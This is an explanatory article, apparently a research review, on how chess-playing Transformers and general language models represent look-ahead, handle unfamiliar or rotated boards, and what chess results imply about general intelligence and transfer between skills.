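To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles and found 609 in which it was split between two first moves that led to different third moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. This would be expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. But the sample is small, the effect varied between types of puzzle, and Cruz says he can't determine whether he observed true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

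### Separate pathways for separate moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* replaces the attention and feed-forward parts of a larger 15-layer Leela network with approximations built from thousands of simple units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a plain meaning in chess. One becomes active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and this description matched the board 99.3% of the time.

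For each candidate move, the researchers collected the features that most influenced the move's probability and traced how those features affect one another. They call the result a reasoning pathway. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. Of all the distinct features in the two sets, an average of only 7% appeared in both, which corresponds to about 13 of the 100 in each set. When the network strongly favored one move, that average fell to 1.6%.

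The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's evidence on alternative lines. However, the design of its output encourages this, because the network calculates each move's score from the vectors at the squares the piece leaves and reaches. Separate pathways therefore don't prove that it looks several moves ahead for each candidate.

In the researchers' main example, White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7.

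The network was uncertain about the mating move even though it had evidently taken into account that the black rook did not guard the pawn on h7. When the researchers copied the "enemy rook defends this square" feature onto h7, as if a black rook guarded the pawn, the move's probability fell to 9.3%. But when they removed White's own pawn from g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability jumped to 91.7%.

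The researchers think the network gives too much weight to defence. In their account, the pawn on g2 makes the queen count as protected, so moving the queen seems less urgent. They tested part of this by strongly suppressing a feature linked to the queen's protection. That raised the probability of the mating move by less than 4 percentage points, compared with 63 points when the pawn was removed, so most of the pawn's influence must work in some other way.

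A simple program that tries every legal move and checks for checkmate would never miss this mate in one. The network may have learned some look-ahead, but it doesn't reliably search even one move deep.

### Forgotten puzzles

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines failures of this kind in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. It reads off the move the network would choose if all layers after a given point contributed nothing. Playing these moves gave a chess rating of 1117 after 12 layers, 1670 after 14 and 2268 after all 15. The early readings are therefore meaningful, and the last few layers add much of the network's strength.

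Sometimes, though, an intermediate reading gives the correct move but the final output does not. The researchers call these puzzles "forgotten". In one example, the solution was a rook sacrifice. The probability the network assigned to it peaked at 88% in the later layers, was still 61% just before the last layer, and ended at 12%. The network chose a safer rook check instead. Yet when the researchers gave it the position after each move, it estimated a 98% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 74% chance of losing after the check.

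Such cases are common. Using selection rules adapted from Jenner and colleagues', the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

The earlier layers may have found these solutions by luck rather than calculation, since about 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice and earlier layers lean towards aggressive moves. To check, the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The researchers also examined forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Deleting the single weight in L12H12 meant that the right move no longer ranked first in 30% of these. Look-ahead clearly contributes to some of these solutions, but luck or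 simpler patterns may explain others.

A learned preference for safe play seems to override the solution. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the internal vectors to weaken the preference for reducing threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same adjustment on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

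Some of that gain may come from more aggressive play, which puzzles tend to reward. With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. A preference for safety is probably sensible in ordinary games, where giving up a rook is usually a mistake. The training method would not have taught the network to reject these sacrifices, because Leela's search puts 93% of its visits on the correct move in forgotten puzzles. More likely, the network carried over a habit from ordinary positions to rare ones where it does harm.

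### Are they real alternatives?

In many tactical puzzles, Leela's network represents later moves and relies on them to choose its current move. This counts against the simplest pattern-matching account, in which the network judges a move only by how the present board looks. In a loose sense, everything the network does is still pattern matching, since fixed weights turn the current board into a move.

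But its look-ahead appears to be made of learned patterns, so this network, at least, does both. Some attention heads follow the way a knight or rook moves, and L12H12 responds to a recurring sequence of captures. Patterns presumably also help select which lines to follow, because the network can't try them all in 15 layers. Leela's full engine combines look-ahead and pattern matching explicitly, using the policy network's probabilities to decide which moves to search first.

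Unlike ratings and puzzle scores, these experiments show that a network can give a wrong answer because later layers overrode a correct calculation. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the layers can't do the task. Finding an algorithm inside a network also doesn't guarantee that the network's output will follow it.

The results also show that a single pass can perform several dependent steps of chess reasoning, but this ability isn't unique to Transformers. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes work by Taufeeque and colleagues on a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. They could read the network's future actions about 50 steps ahead, and changing those internal plans changed its behavior.

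The important difference between learned look-ahead and a search program is reliability. A search program applies the rules of chess the same way in any legal position, while a learned procedure may work only in positions that resemble those it was trained on. These researchers mostly tested it on puzzles from real games, the kind of chess it is most likely to handle well.

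## What happens when chess positions are unlike the training data?

Puzzles from real games resemble a chess network's training data even when the exact positions are new. To test how well the network's skill generalizes, researchers need out-of-distribution positions, meaning positions different in kind from those it trained on.

In chess positions unlike its training data, a model can follow the rules without adapting its strategy. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has fully learned them should still make legal moves. Choosing a good move is harder when familiar plans no longer fit, and strong human players might also do worse.

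### Extra queens and crowds of knights

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with the same 16-layer design and 270 million weights as DeepMind's largest. They used DeepMind's ChessBench data but removed every board where a player had more pieces of one type than a chess set provides, such as a second queen, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards arise only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, and they made up less than half a percent of the data.

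The network gives a probability to each of 1,968 conceivable moves, and the program plays the most probable one even if it is illegal. The network is much weaker than DeepMind's, partly because it was trained only on Stockfish's best move in each position, the least effective training target that Ruoss and colleagues compared. It also had fewer training examples, about 2.6 billion compared with roughly 40 billion for DeepMind's.

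| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions from games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Positions from games with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

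On the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, which has to stay put because it shields its own king. Since 342 of the boards had a pinned piece, the network usually followed this rule too. By the end of training, it also put nearly all of its probability on legal moves in these puzzles, so it was doing more than finding one legal move per board.

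Exact recall can't explain this, because the training data had no boards of these kinds. Mészáros and colleagues call it compositional generalisation, which means applying known parts in new combinations. A network that has learned how knights move can apply this to a third knight, or to any number of them. Interpolation could also explain the three-knight boards, since they are still close to boards with two. The crowded boards are harder to explain this way, because nine moves in ten were legal even with two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights against a lone black king.

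That is still well short of mastery. On boards with extra pieces, 2.8% of the network's moves were illegal. A player with that error rate would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one.

Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret because it depends on how many good moves a position has. A puzzle has one, while an opening position has several. On the crowded boards, White wins with almost any sensible move, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake. Mészáros and colleagues don't report how many of the network's moves still won. But the network chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves only 13.8% of the time. These boards have dozens of legal moves, so picking at random might have done about as well.

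The network seems to have carried over its opening habits from standard chess to shuffled starting positions they didn't suit. In 695 of 959 of these positions, it opened with a pawn to d4 or c4, two of the usual first moves in standard chess. Stockfish chose one of those moves in 267 positions, and in the rest it chose many different moves, depending on where the pieces stood.

### Two chess variants

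The shuffled positions come from Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns identically for both players and keeps the aim of the game the same. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The researchers had the network play Chess960 against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and Horde against five weakened versions of a related program. They also let it play on Lichess.

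| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Share of points in the tournament | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

The network played a good deal worse against Stockfish in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, but its Lichess rating was no lower than in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because the opponents differ. Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both variants, so shuffling the pieces doesn't weaken it. People rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns that they can't use in Chess960, so they play worse too. If they get worse by the same amount as the network, the network's rating doesn't change.

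This is plausible, but the two Lichess ratings are hard to compare. DeepMind's network played people in 14% of its rated standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games. It was rated much higher against people than against programs, so the larger share of human opponents may have raised its Chess960 rating. Its average opponent was also much stronger in Chess960 (2041, compared with 1572), and it lost 63% of those games. The tournament is the better comparison because the network faced the same programs each time. In the tournament's Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network's trouble wasn't limited to the opening.

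In Horde, the network won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Its input does not specify which variant is being played, so it could not detect that the goal had changed. It probably did better as Black because capturing pieces, which is usually a good idea in standard chess, is Black's whole aim in Horde. This is better described as carrying over a habit from standard chess than as adapting to Horde.

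### Language models on scrambled boards

General language models learn chess incidentally, from whatever text about it is in their largely unpublished training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, therefore estimated how familiar a position was likely to be. They built three sets of 500 positions:

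- Familiar positions had each occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of games by strong players.
- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the normal setup, and did not appear in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares.

The models received each chess position in FEN, the standard one-line notation, and had to name the best move and briefly justify it. FEN describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, "3r2k1" means three empty squares, a black rook, two empty squares, the black king and one empty square.

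The table gives the share of illegal moves. The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and a target square, while the others are for moves in ordinary chess notation, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model and setting | Familiar | Near | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
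| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the rise in illegal moves their strongest evidence, since the rules don't change from one set to the next. But the random positions are also harder because the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has to stop the threat to the king, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not. Depending on the model, these positions account for 57% to 97% of all illegal moves in the random set. Illegal moves still become more common when these positions are excluded, rising for GPT-4o from 32.7% in the near set to 51.7% in the random set.

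Claude's 72% also needs a correction. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and on 200 of the 500 random positions it ran out of space because it started reasoning in plain text, against the instructions. Without those answers, its illegal share is 54.3%. The omitted positions may have been unusually hard, so this isn't a fair estimate of how Claude would do with more room, but the limit clearly doesn't explain all of the rise from 2.2%.

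Leela Chess Zero, which the researchers included as a reference, made no illegal moves. That doesn't show whether its network has learned the rules, because the program around the network only considers legal moves. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained is a fairer comparison because it could make illegal moves, and it seldom did. It is also a Transformer, and far smaller than a leading language model. The language models' trouble with legal moves therefore probably has more to do with their training data and how they received the position than with the architecture. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different kinds of unusual board. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing specialised chess networks on their random positions, which would settle whether the architecture is responsible.

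### Does reasoning only amplify memory?

To measure the quality of moves, Pleiss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the position before and after each one, from the point of view of the player who moved:

$$\text{loss}=\min\big(\max(0,\;e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{after}}),\;1000\big)$$

The evaluations e are in centipawns, and an illegal move counts as the maximum loss of 1,000. Even with illegal moves excluded, none of the three GPT generations tested at the lowest settings did better on random positions than a program choosing legal moves at random. On familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost 26 centipawns on average, about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves.

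Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate cut its average loss, counting illegal moves, by about 40 centipawns on familiar positions and about 550 on random ones. The researchers still conclude that current chains of thought act primarily as "amplifiers of memorization". One of their reasons is that GPT-5 wrote the most on random positions but gained the least per token. The first three rows of this table show their results, and the last shows the score that perfect play would have earned.

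| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Familiar | Near | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens per position | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
| Reduction in average loss | 77.2% | 85.3% | 64.7% |
| Reduction per 1,000 tokens | 22.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Highest possible reduction per 1,000 tokens | 29.2% | 8.5% | 5.9% |

Measuring the reduction in loss per token made a lower score on random positions almost inevitable. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so a model that writes five times as much about a harder position has to score lower per token. Even if GPT-5 had played every random position perfectly, it would have scored 5.9%, far below the 22.5% it got on familiar ones. The reductions in loss also don't fit the conclusion well. The largest was on near positions, which don't appear in the database, so reasoning probably wasn't amplifying memory of those exact positions.

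The researchers also compare losses between sets as a ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{average loss on random positions}}{\text{average loss on familiar positions}}$$

With more reasoning, this ratio rose from about 16 to 25, which the paper describes as a wider generalisation gap. But the gap in centipawns shrank from about 800 to 290. The ratio grew because GPT-5 had almost stopped making mistakes on familiar positions, which made the denominator very small. Leela's average loss also varied by a factor of about 14 across the three sets, even though it searches explicitly, so some of the gap probably arises because mistakes on a random board lose more centipawns.

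The absolute gains have the opposite weakness, because a model that plays badly at first has more room to improve. Neither measure can separate novelty from difficulty, and Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't either.

GPT-5's remaining errors are more informative. Moderate reasoning reduced its illegal moves on random boards to 0.9% when the player to move wasn't in check, but 21.9% of its moves were still illegal when the player was in check. In one example, White is in check and should move the king aside, after which a pawn will become a queen. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose a move that left White in check, while with moderate reasoning it got out of check by capturing with a knight, which is legal but loses the game. On random positions, its moves still lost an average of about 300 centipawns each, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

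Nobody gave the same positions to people. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people would become slower but would still follow the rules, and they cite an experiment in which players made errors less than 1% of the time when chess pieces appeared as unfamiliar letters. But players in that experiment only had to detect one kind of check. People also normally see a board, and someone who had to read "3r2k1" and seven more rows like it without drawing a diagram would presumably make some illegal moves.

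The researchers also report diminishing progress. Across all positions, average loss fell by 33% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then by 14% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Two steps are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5 was run with its reasoning set to the minimum. On random positions, its loss was about 6% lower than GPT-4o's at that setting, but would have been roughly two thirds lower with moderate reasoning.

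### Misread boards

Rotating the board can make a chess position unfamiliar without making it harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) rotated 500 positions by 180 degrees. They used positions without pawns because pawns move in only one direction, so rotating them would have changed the game. Rotating the other pieces preserves every threat, every possible capture and the correct evaluation. The researchers asked six language models to evaluate both versions of each position.

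All six models failed. Even the most consistent one gave evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. Across the 3,000 requests for each version, the models declined to evaluate 355 of the original positions and 1,367 of the rotated ones. The reason given was usually that the rotated position was illegal, though every rotated position was legal. In 818 cases, the response stated that one side had more than one king.

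These models were apparently wrong about which pieces were on the board, so a failure to apply the rules of chess can't be the whole explanation. The rotation put White's king on one of the two rows farthest from its usual place in 444 of the 500 positions. The models' interpretation of the text may have depended partly on where pieces normally stand.

Hu and colleagues tested the models' evaluations of positions instead of their moves. Five of the six models ran without reasoning, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed the same pattern even with reasoning. Milder changes did less damage. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73% of the pairs when the researchers flipped boards from left to right, and on 97% when they restated ordinary positions in plain English. The restated positions came from the early stages of real games, so the 97% figure doesn't show that plain English would help with strange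 boards.

Language models also misread normal positions. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested models on 3,500 questions, ranging from the basic rules to judging which side stands better. GPT-5 got 79.3% right with reasoning and 44.0% without. Its mistakes with reasoning included invented or misplaced pieces, illegal moves, and wrong answers after sound analysis. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt raised models' scores considerably.

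The same test measures knowledge of the rules separately from judgement. GPT-5 with reasoning answered 97% of the questions about rules and board states correctly. When it had to pick the engine's evaluation from five options, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The positions came mostly from ordinary play, so unfamiliarity can't explain the weak judgement.

### The same game in another format

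How well a language model plays also depends on how the game is presented to it. In the comparisons by Ruoss and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, was given the record of the moves so far to continue, and it reached a Lichess rating of 1755 against other programs. In the study by Pleiss and colleagues, the related chat model GPT-3.5-turbo was given positions in FEN notation and made illegal moves in 63% of even the familiar ones. Websites contain many game records, so continuing one is very similar to the task a language model is trained on. The two models' later training also differed, which may explain part of the contrast.

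Newer models can do much worse in another format. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) has a model hold a short conversation before every move, in which it can request the current board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. The model receives no record of the game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low setting, reached a rating of only 758.

The two ratings are on different scales. The 1755 comes from games on Lichess, while Kolasani and colleagues estimated the 758 from games against a chess engine whose skill levels correspond roughly to Chess.com ratings. The gap of almost 1,000 points therefore doesn't measure the difference in playing strength, although the scales alone are unlikely to account for it.

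Much of the difficulty came from having to play through a conversation. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training in reasoning won less than 1% of their games and lost 72% through errors such as repeatedly giving an invalid instruction. Reasoning models won 45% on average. Kolasani and colleagues then varied the setup for two reasoning models. The table gives the share of points these two models won against the random opponent, with a draw counting as half a point.

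| Setup | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board given in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board and legal moves supplied automatically | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| No list of legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Each figure comes from only 30 games, so differences of ten points or so may be due to chance. But the choice of notation alone seems to have made a difference of about 20 points for o4-mini and almost none for Grok. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok's score sharply and may have raised o4-mini's. A language model's chess score therefore depends partly on how the test presents the game.

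The same caution applies to Pleiss and colleagues, who gave positions only in FEN. Their results held for two ways of writing the answer, but they didn't test other ways of presenting the board. A strange board produces a strange FEN string, which a language model may split into unfamiliar tokens. This could add to the errors on random positions.

### The strongest models of 2026

The most recent results are mixed. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to random play. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the company's public Game Arena competition ranks language models by their chess matches against each other. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led this ranking early in the year, with a large improvement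 over the previous generation. The ranking doesn't show how the models would do against people or chess engines.

chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* does use chess engines as reference points. It gives GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting, an estimated rating of 1996 from 61 games, with a plausible range of about 1900 to 2100. That is the level of a good club player and far below specialised engines. Astra was only eleventh on the list, slightly behind the much smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, although that model's estimate rests on just 11 games.

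The best general models now play much better than the earlier ones that lost to random moves. But these rankings all seem to come from ordinary games, so they can't show whether the gap between familiar and scrambled positions has closed. Pleiss and colleagues have published their code and positions, and a program can generate new random boards that no model has seen. Repeating the test on Astra with its reasoning turned on would be fairly cheap, and it would be more informative if human players got the same boards.

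## What can results in chess show about general intelligence?

DeepMind's chess Transformer plays at master level without search, and it is tempting to conclude that the same design could learn anything. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A Transformer learned to play strong chess, mostly in positions that were not in its training data.
2. Looking up stored answers can't explain this, so Transformers can do more than look things up.
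3. Chess is representative of intellectual work, so a design that can learn chess can learn any intellectual task that people can do.
4. A design that can learn any such task can deliver general intelligence.

The experiments support premises 1 and 2, but the argument fails at premise 3, which nothing in the chess results supports. One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that transformers can only look things up, but one success doesn't show that they can learn every intellectual task.

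Premise 4 has a smaller gap. Even if some Transformer could learn each task, every task might need its own network and training run. The result would be a collection of specialists rather than one system that can do all the tasks and learn new ones.

### What makes chess convenient

Chess has several features that make it easier to train a network, and many intellectual tasks lack at least one of them.

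| Feature | In chess | A task without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | The same in every game | Giving tax advice, since legislators and courts keep changing the rules |
| Full information | Both players see the whole board | Diagnosing a patient from a few symptoms and tests |
| A near-perfect teacher | Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human | Working on an open problem in mathematics |
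| Billions of labelled examples | 15.3 billion evaluated moves | Planning the first crewed mission to Mars |
| A clear result | Win, draw or loss | Writing a history of a war, which experts judge by different standards |

Stockfish, the Transformer's teacher, took decades to build. Ruoss and colleagues explain that Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small neural network, which learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. The Transformer therefore inherited human chess knowledge indirectly, through two versions of Stockfish. In a field without a comparable teacher, someone would have to build one before training a Transformer this way.

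Some of these features can substitute for others. AlphaZero learned without a teacher or labelled examples because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it could generate its own data by playing against itself. Mathematics problems with checkable answers and programs with automatic tests have a similar advantage, which helps explain why reinforcement learning works well for them. It's harder to see how to train a network on tasks where nobody can easily check the result.

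Chess is a hard test in one respect, because it has far too many positions to memorise. Pleiss and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's estimate of about 10⁴³ possible positions, and DeepMind's data contain only 530 million. The network's success is evidence that it can generalise, but only within a game that suited its training unusually well.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was a reasonable guess at the time, since the only strong chess players were people, who relied on planning, memory and judgement.

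IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It used special-purpose chips to search about 200 million positions per second and judged them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Its skill didn't carry over to other intellectual tasks, because almost everything that made it strong was specific to chess.

AlphaZero was a much more general achievement. DeepMind used one learning method and one basic network design for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and gave the program only the rules of each game. This is good evidence that the training method is general, at least for board games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that had mastered chess could not play Go.

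Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring skills efficiently helps explain why chess misled people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for other things. A machine's skill may instead come from its engineers or from an enormous amount of practice.

Someone who studied a new position every ten seconds, ten hours a day, for 50 years would see about 66 million positions. DeepMind's Transformer trained on eight times as many, with an evaluation of every legal move in each. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people start with more useful built-in knowledge, which Chollet's measure would have to take into account. But it gives no reason to think that the network learns efficiently.

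### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a result should change someone's beliefs:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}$$

Here P(H) is the probability someone gives a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. Suppose she considers three hypotheses: Transformers only look things up, they can learn tasks with convenient features like those of chess but not every task, or they can learn every intellectual task people can do. All the numbers below are invented.

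| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of strong chess if true | Product | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only look things up | 20% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| Learn convenient tasks | 40% | 0.90 | 0.360 | 48.5% |
| Learn every task | 40% | 0.95 | 0.380 | 51.2% |

The chess result almost eliminates the lookup hypothesis but barely distinguishes between the other two, because both predict strong chess. Her belief that Transformers can learn every task rises from 40% to 51%, but nearly all of that increase comes from ruling out lookup. Its odds relative to the "convenient tasks" hypothesis rise only by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

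A second success on a task like chess would add little evidence. A task with changing rules, few examples and no teacher would be a more useful test. Suppose someone is 51% confident that a Transformer can learn every task, and otherwise thinks it can learn only convenient ones like chess. If she gives it a 60% chance of passing the test in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, a pass would raise her confidence that it can learn every task to 86%.

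A sceptic who predicted that no network could play chess well without search can't later say that the "convenient tasks" hypothesis made strong chess 90% likely all along. If sceptics change which tasks count as convenient after every success, no result can count against their hypothesis, so its fit with the results is weaker evidence for it.

### What do illegal moves show?

The same standard applies to failures. The language models' illegal moves on unfamiliar boards are only weak evidence that a model lacks general ability, because some may come from misreading the board, and a generally able system that had to answer at once might make them too. Pleiss and colleagues nonetheless conclude from these moves that robust performance will need "mechanisms beyond scale".

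Chess results are stronger evidence against uniform competence. A model that follows the rules on familiar boards but breaks them on unfamiliar ones is not equally reliable everywhere, whatever the cause. If general intelligence means competence across everything people can do, then a model that persistently fails at something most people can manage doesn't have it, provided the test gives the model the same time and chance to work through the problem that people get.

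Even such a failure would be evidence mainly against that model, not against every Transformer, because the Transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained rarely broke the rules. The longer reasoning that helped GPT-5 may count as a mechanism beyond scale, but it didn't require a new architecture.

### Teaching chess to language models

Researchers can test directly whether skills transfer between games and other tasks, for example by checking whether a general language model can use its existing abilities to play chess well. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three open models of 3 to 8 billion weights. The models read a position and a list of legal moves, wrote out their reasoning and chose a move.

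The researchers compared two kinds of reward for the reinforcement learning. One gave a point only if the move matched the puzzle's solution. The other scored each move with DeepMind's 270-million-weight chess Transformer, so a decent move earned partial credit. The Transformer's scores generally worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing useful without them. But performance levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved.

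Hwang and colleagues next trained the models to imitate 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3, then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote more thorough analyses but solved no more puzzles, and one got worse. In a separate test of models without the chess training, none could write down the correct position after one to five moves. Asked to pick the better of two moves, even the best models were right only slightly more than half the time. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies knowledge a model already has, and that these models' earlier training had included too little about chess.

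The Transformer architecture doesn't explain the language models' poor results, because the judge model is also a Transformer and solves 95.4% of the same set of puzzles. It is less than a tenth the size of the smallest language model. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older general language model, solved 66.5% in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, though it received the full record of each game.

In Hwang and colleagues' main setup, each model also had far less chess training than the judge, with about 154,000 attempts at choosing a move compared with about 41 billion training examples. The experiment therefore shows that these models' general abilities didn't quickly turn into chess skill. The researchers didn't test how well the models might play with much more chess in their training, or whether learning chess helped with anything else.

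### From simple games to mathematics

A single network can learn many skills. DeepMind's Gato (2022), a Transformer with about 1.2 billion weights, learned from recordings of 604 tasks, including playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It did all of them with the same weights, whereas AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. But this doesn't show that learning one skill makes a network better at another.

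To test that, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three simple games and then gave them problems in mathematics and science. The games were tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved along with it.

A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Because one side often has an advantage, the researchers subtracted the average result b for that game and side:

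$$A=R-b$$

If the first player's average result is 0.4, a win gives A = 0.6 and a loss gives A = −1.4. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the text the model wrote during the game in proportion to A. Without this correction for the average result, models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell.

The table shows average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 game records from a larger language model.

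| Model | Before | After imitating game records | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains of about ten points are striking because none of the games contains advanced mathematics. Liu and colleagues think that the games taught reusable habits, such as going through cases one by one. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of the games they sampled and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They also found that playing against random opponents made performance collapse and that playing against fixed opponents gave smaller gains, so playing the games was not enough by itself.

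But the models that improved most were "base" models, which hadn't yet had the usual training to follow instructions and answer questions. The two models with further training improved by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have mostly taught the base models to use knowledge they already had.

The researchers' own game results also suggest this. Across six different games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest base model won an average of 18.7% of matches before self-play training and 59.5% afterwards, while a model with ordinary instruction training won 57.6%. The self-play model had practised three of the six games.

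Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, had trouble reproducing the effect when they ran the official SPIRAL code on the smallest model. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, below the untrained model's 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported an improvement from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop may amount to two answers. On a larger set of 500 problems, the new run scored about 71%, against 78.2% in the original study.

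Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins can teach tricks that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". In their version, GPT-4 reads the games and rates the model's reasoning, and the training signal becomes

$$A'=A\,\varphi+0.2\,\psi$$

where φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops over the game. If A is 0.6, a win with purely game-specific reasoning that doesn't develop counts for nothing, while one with fully abstract and developing reasoning counts for 0.8.

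This raised the AMC-23 score to 60%. The score on AIME 2024, a harder competition, rose from 10% to 20%, or about three more correct answers out of 30. But GPT-4 also supplied a judgement about what good reasoning looks like, so the gains can't be credited to the games alone.

### Games with pictures

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model, which accepts images and text, on two games. In Snake, where a growing snake has to reach apples without crashing, the model learned to pick the best and worst next moves. In the other game, it learned to tell how far an object had been rotated. Training on both raised its average on three tests of visual mathematics from 47.7% to 50.6%, and on geometry from 44.8% to 57.1%.

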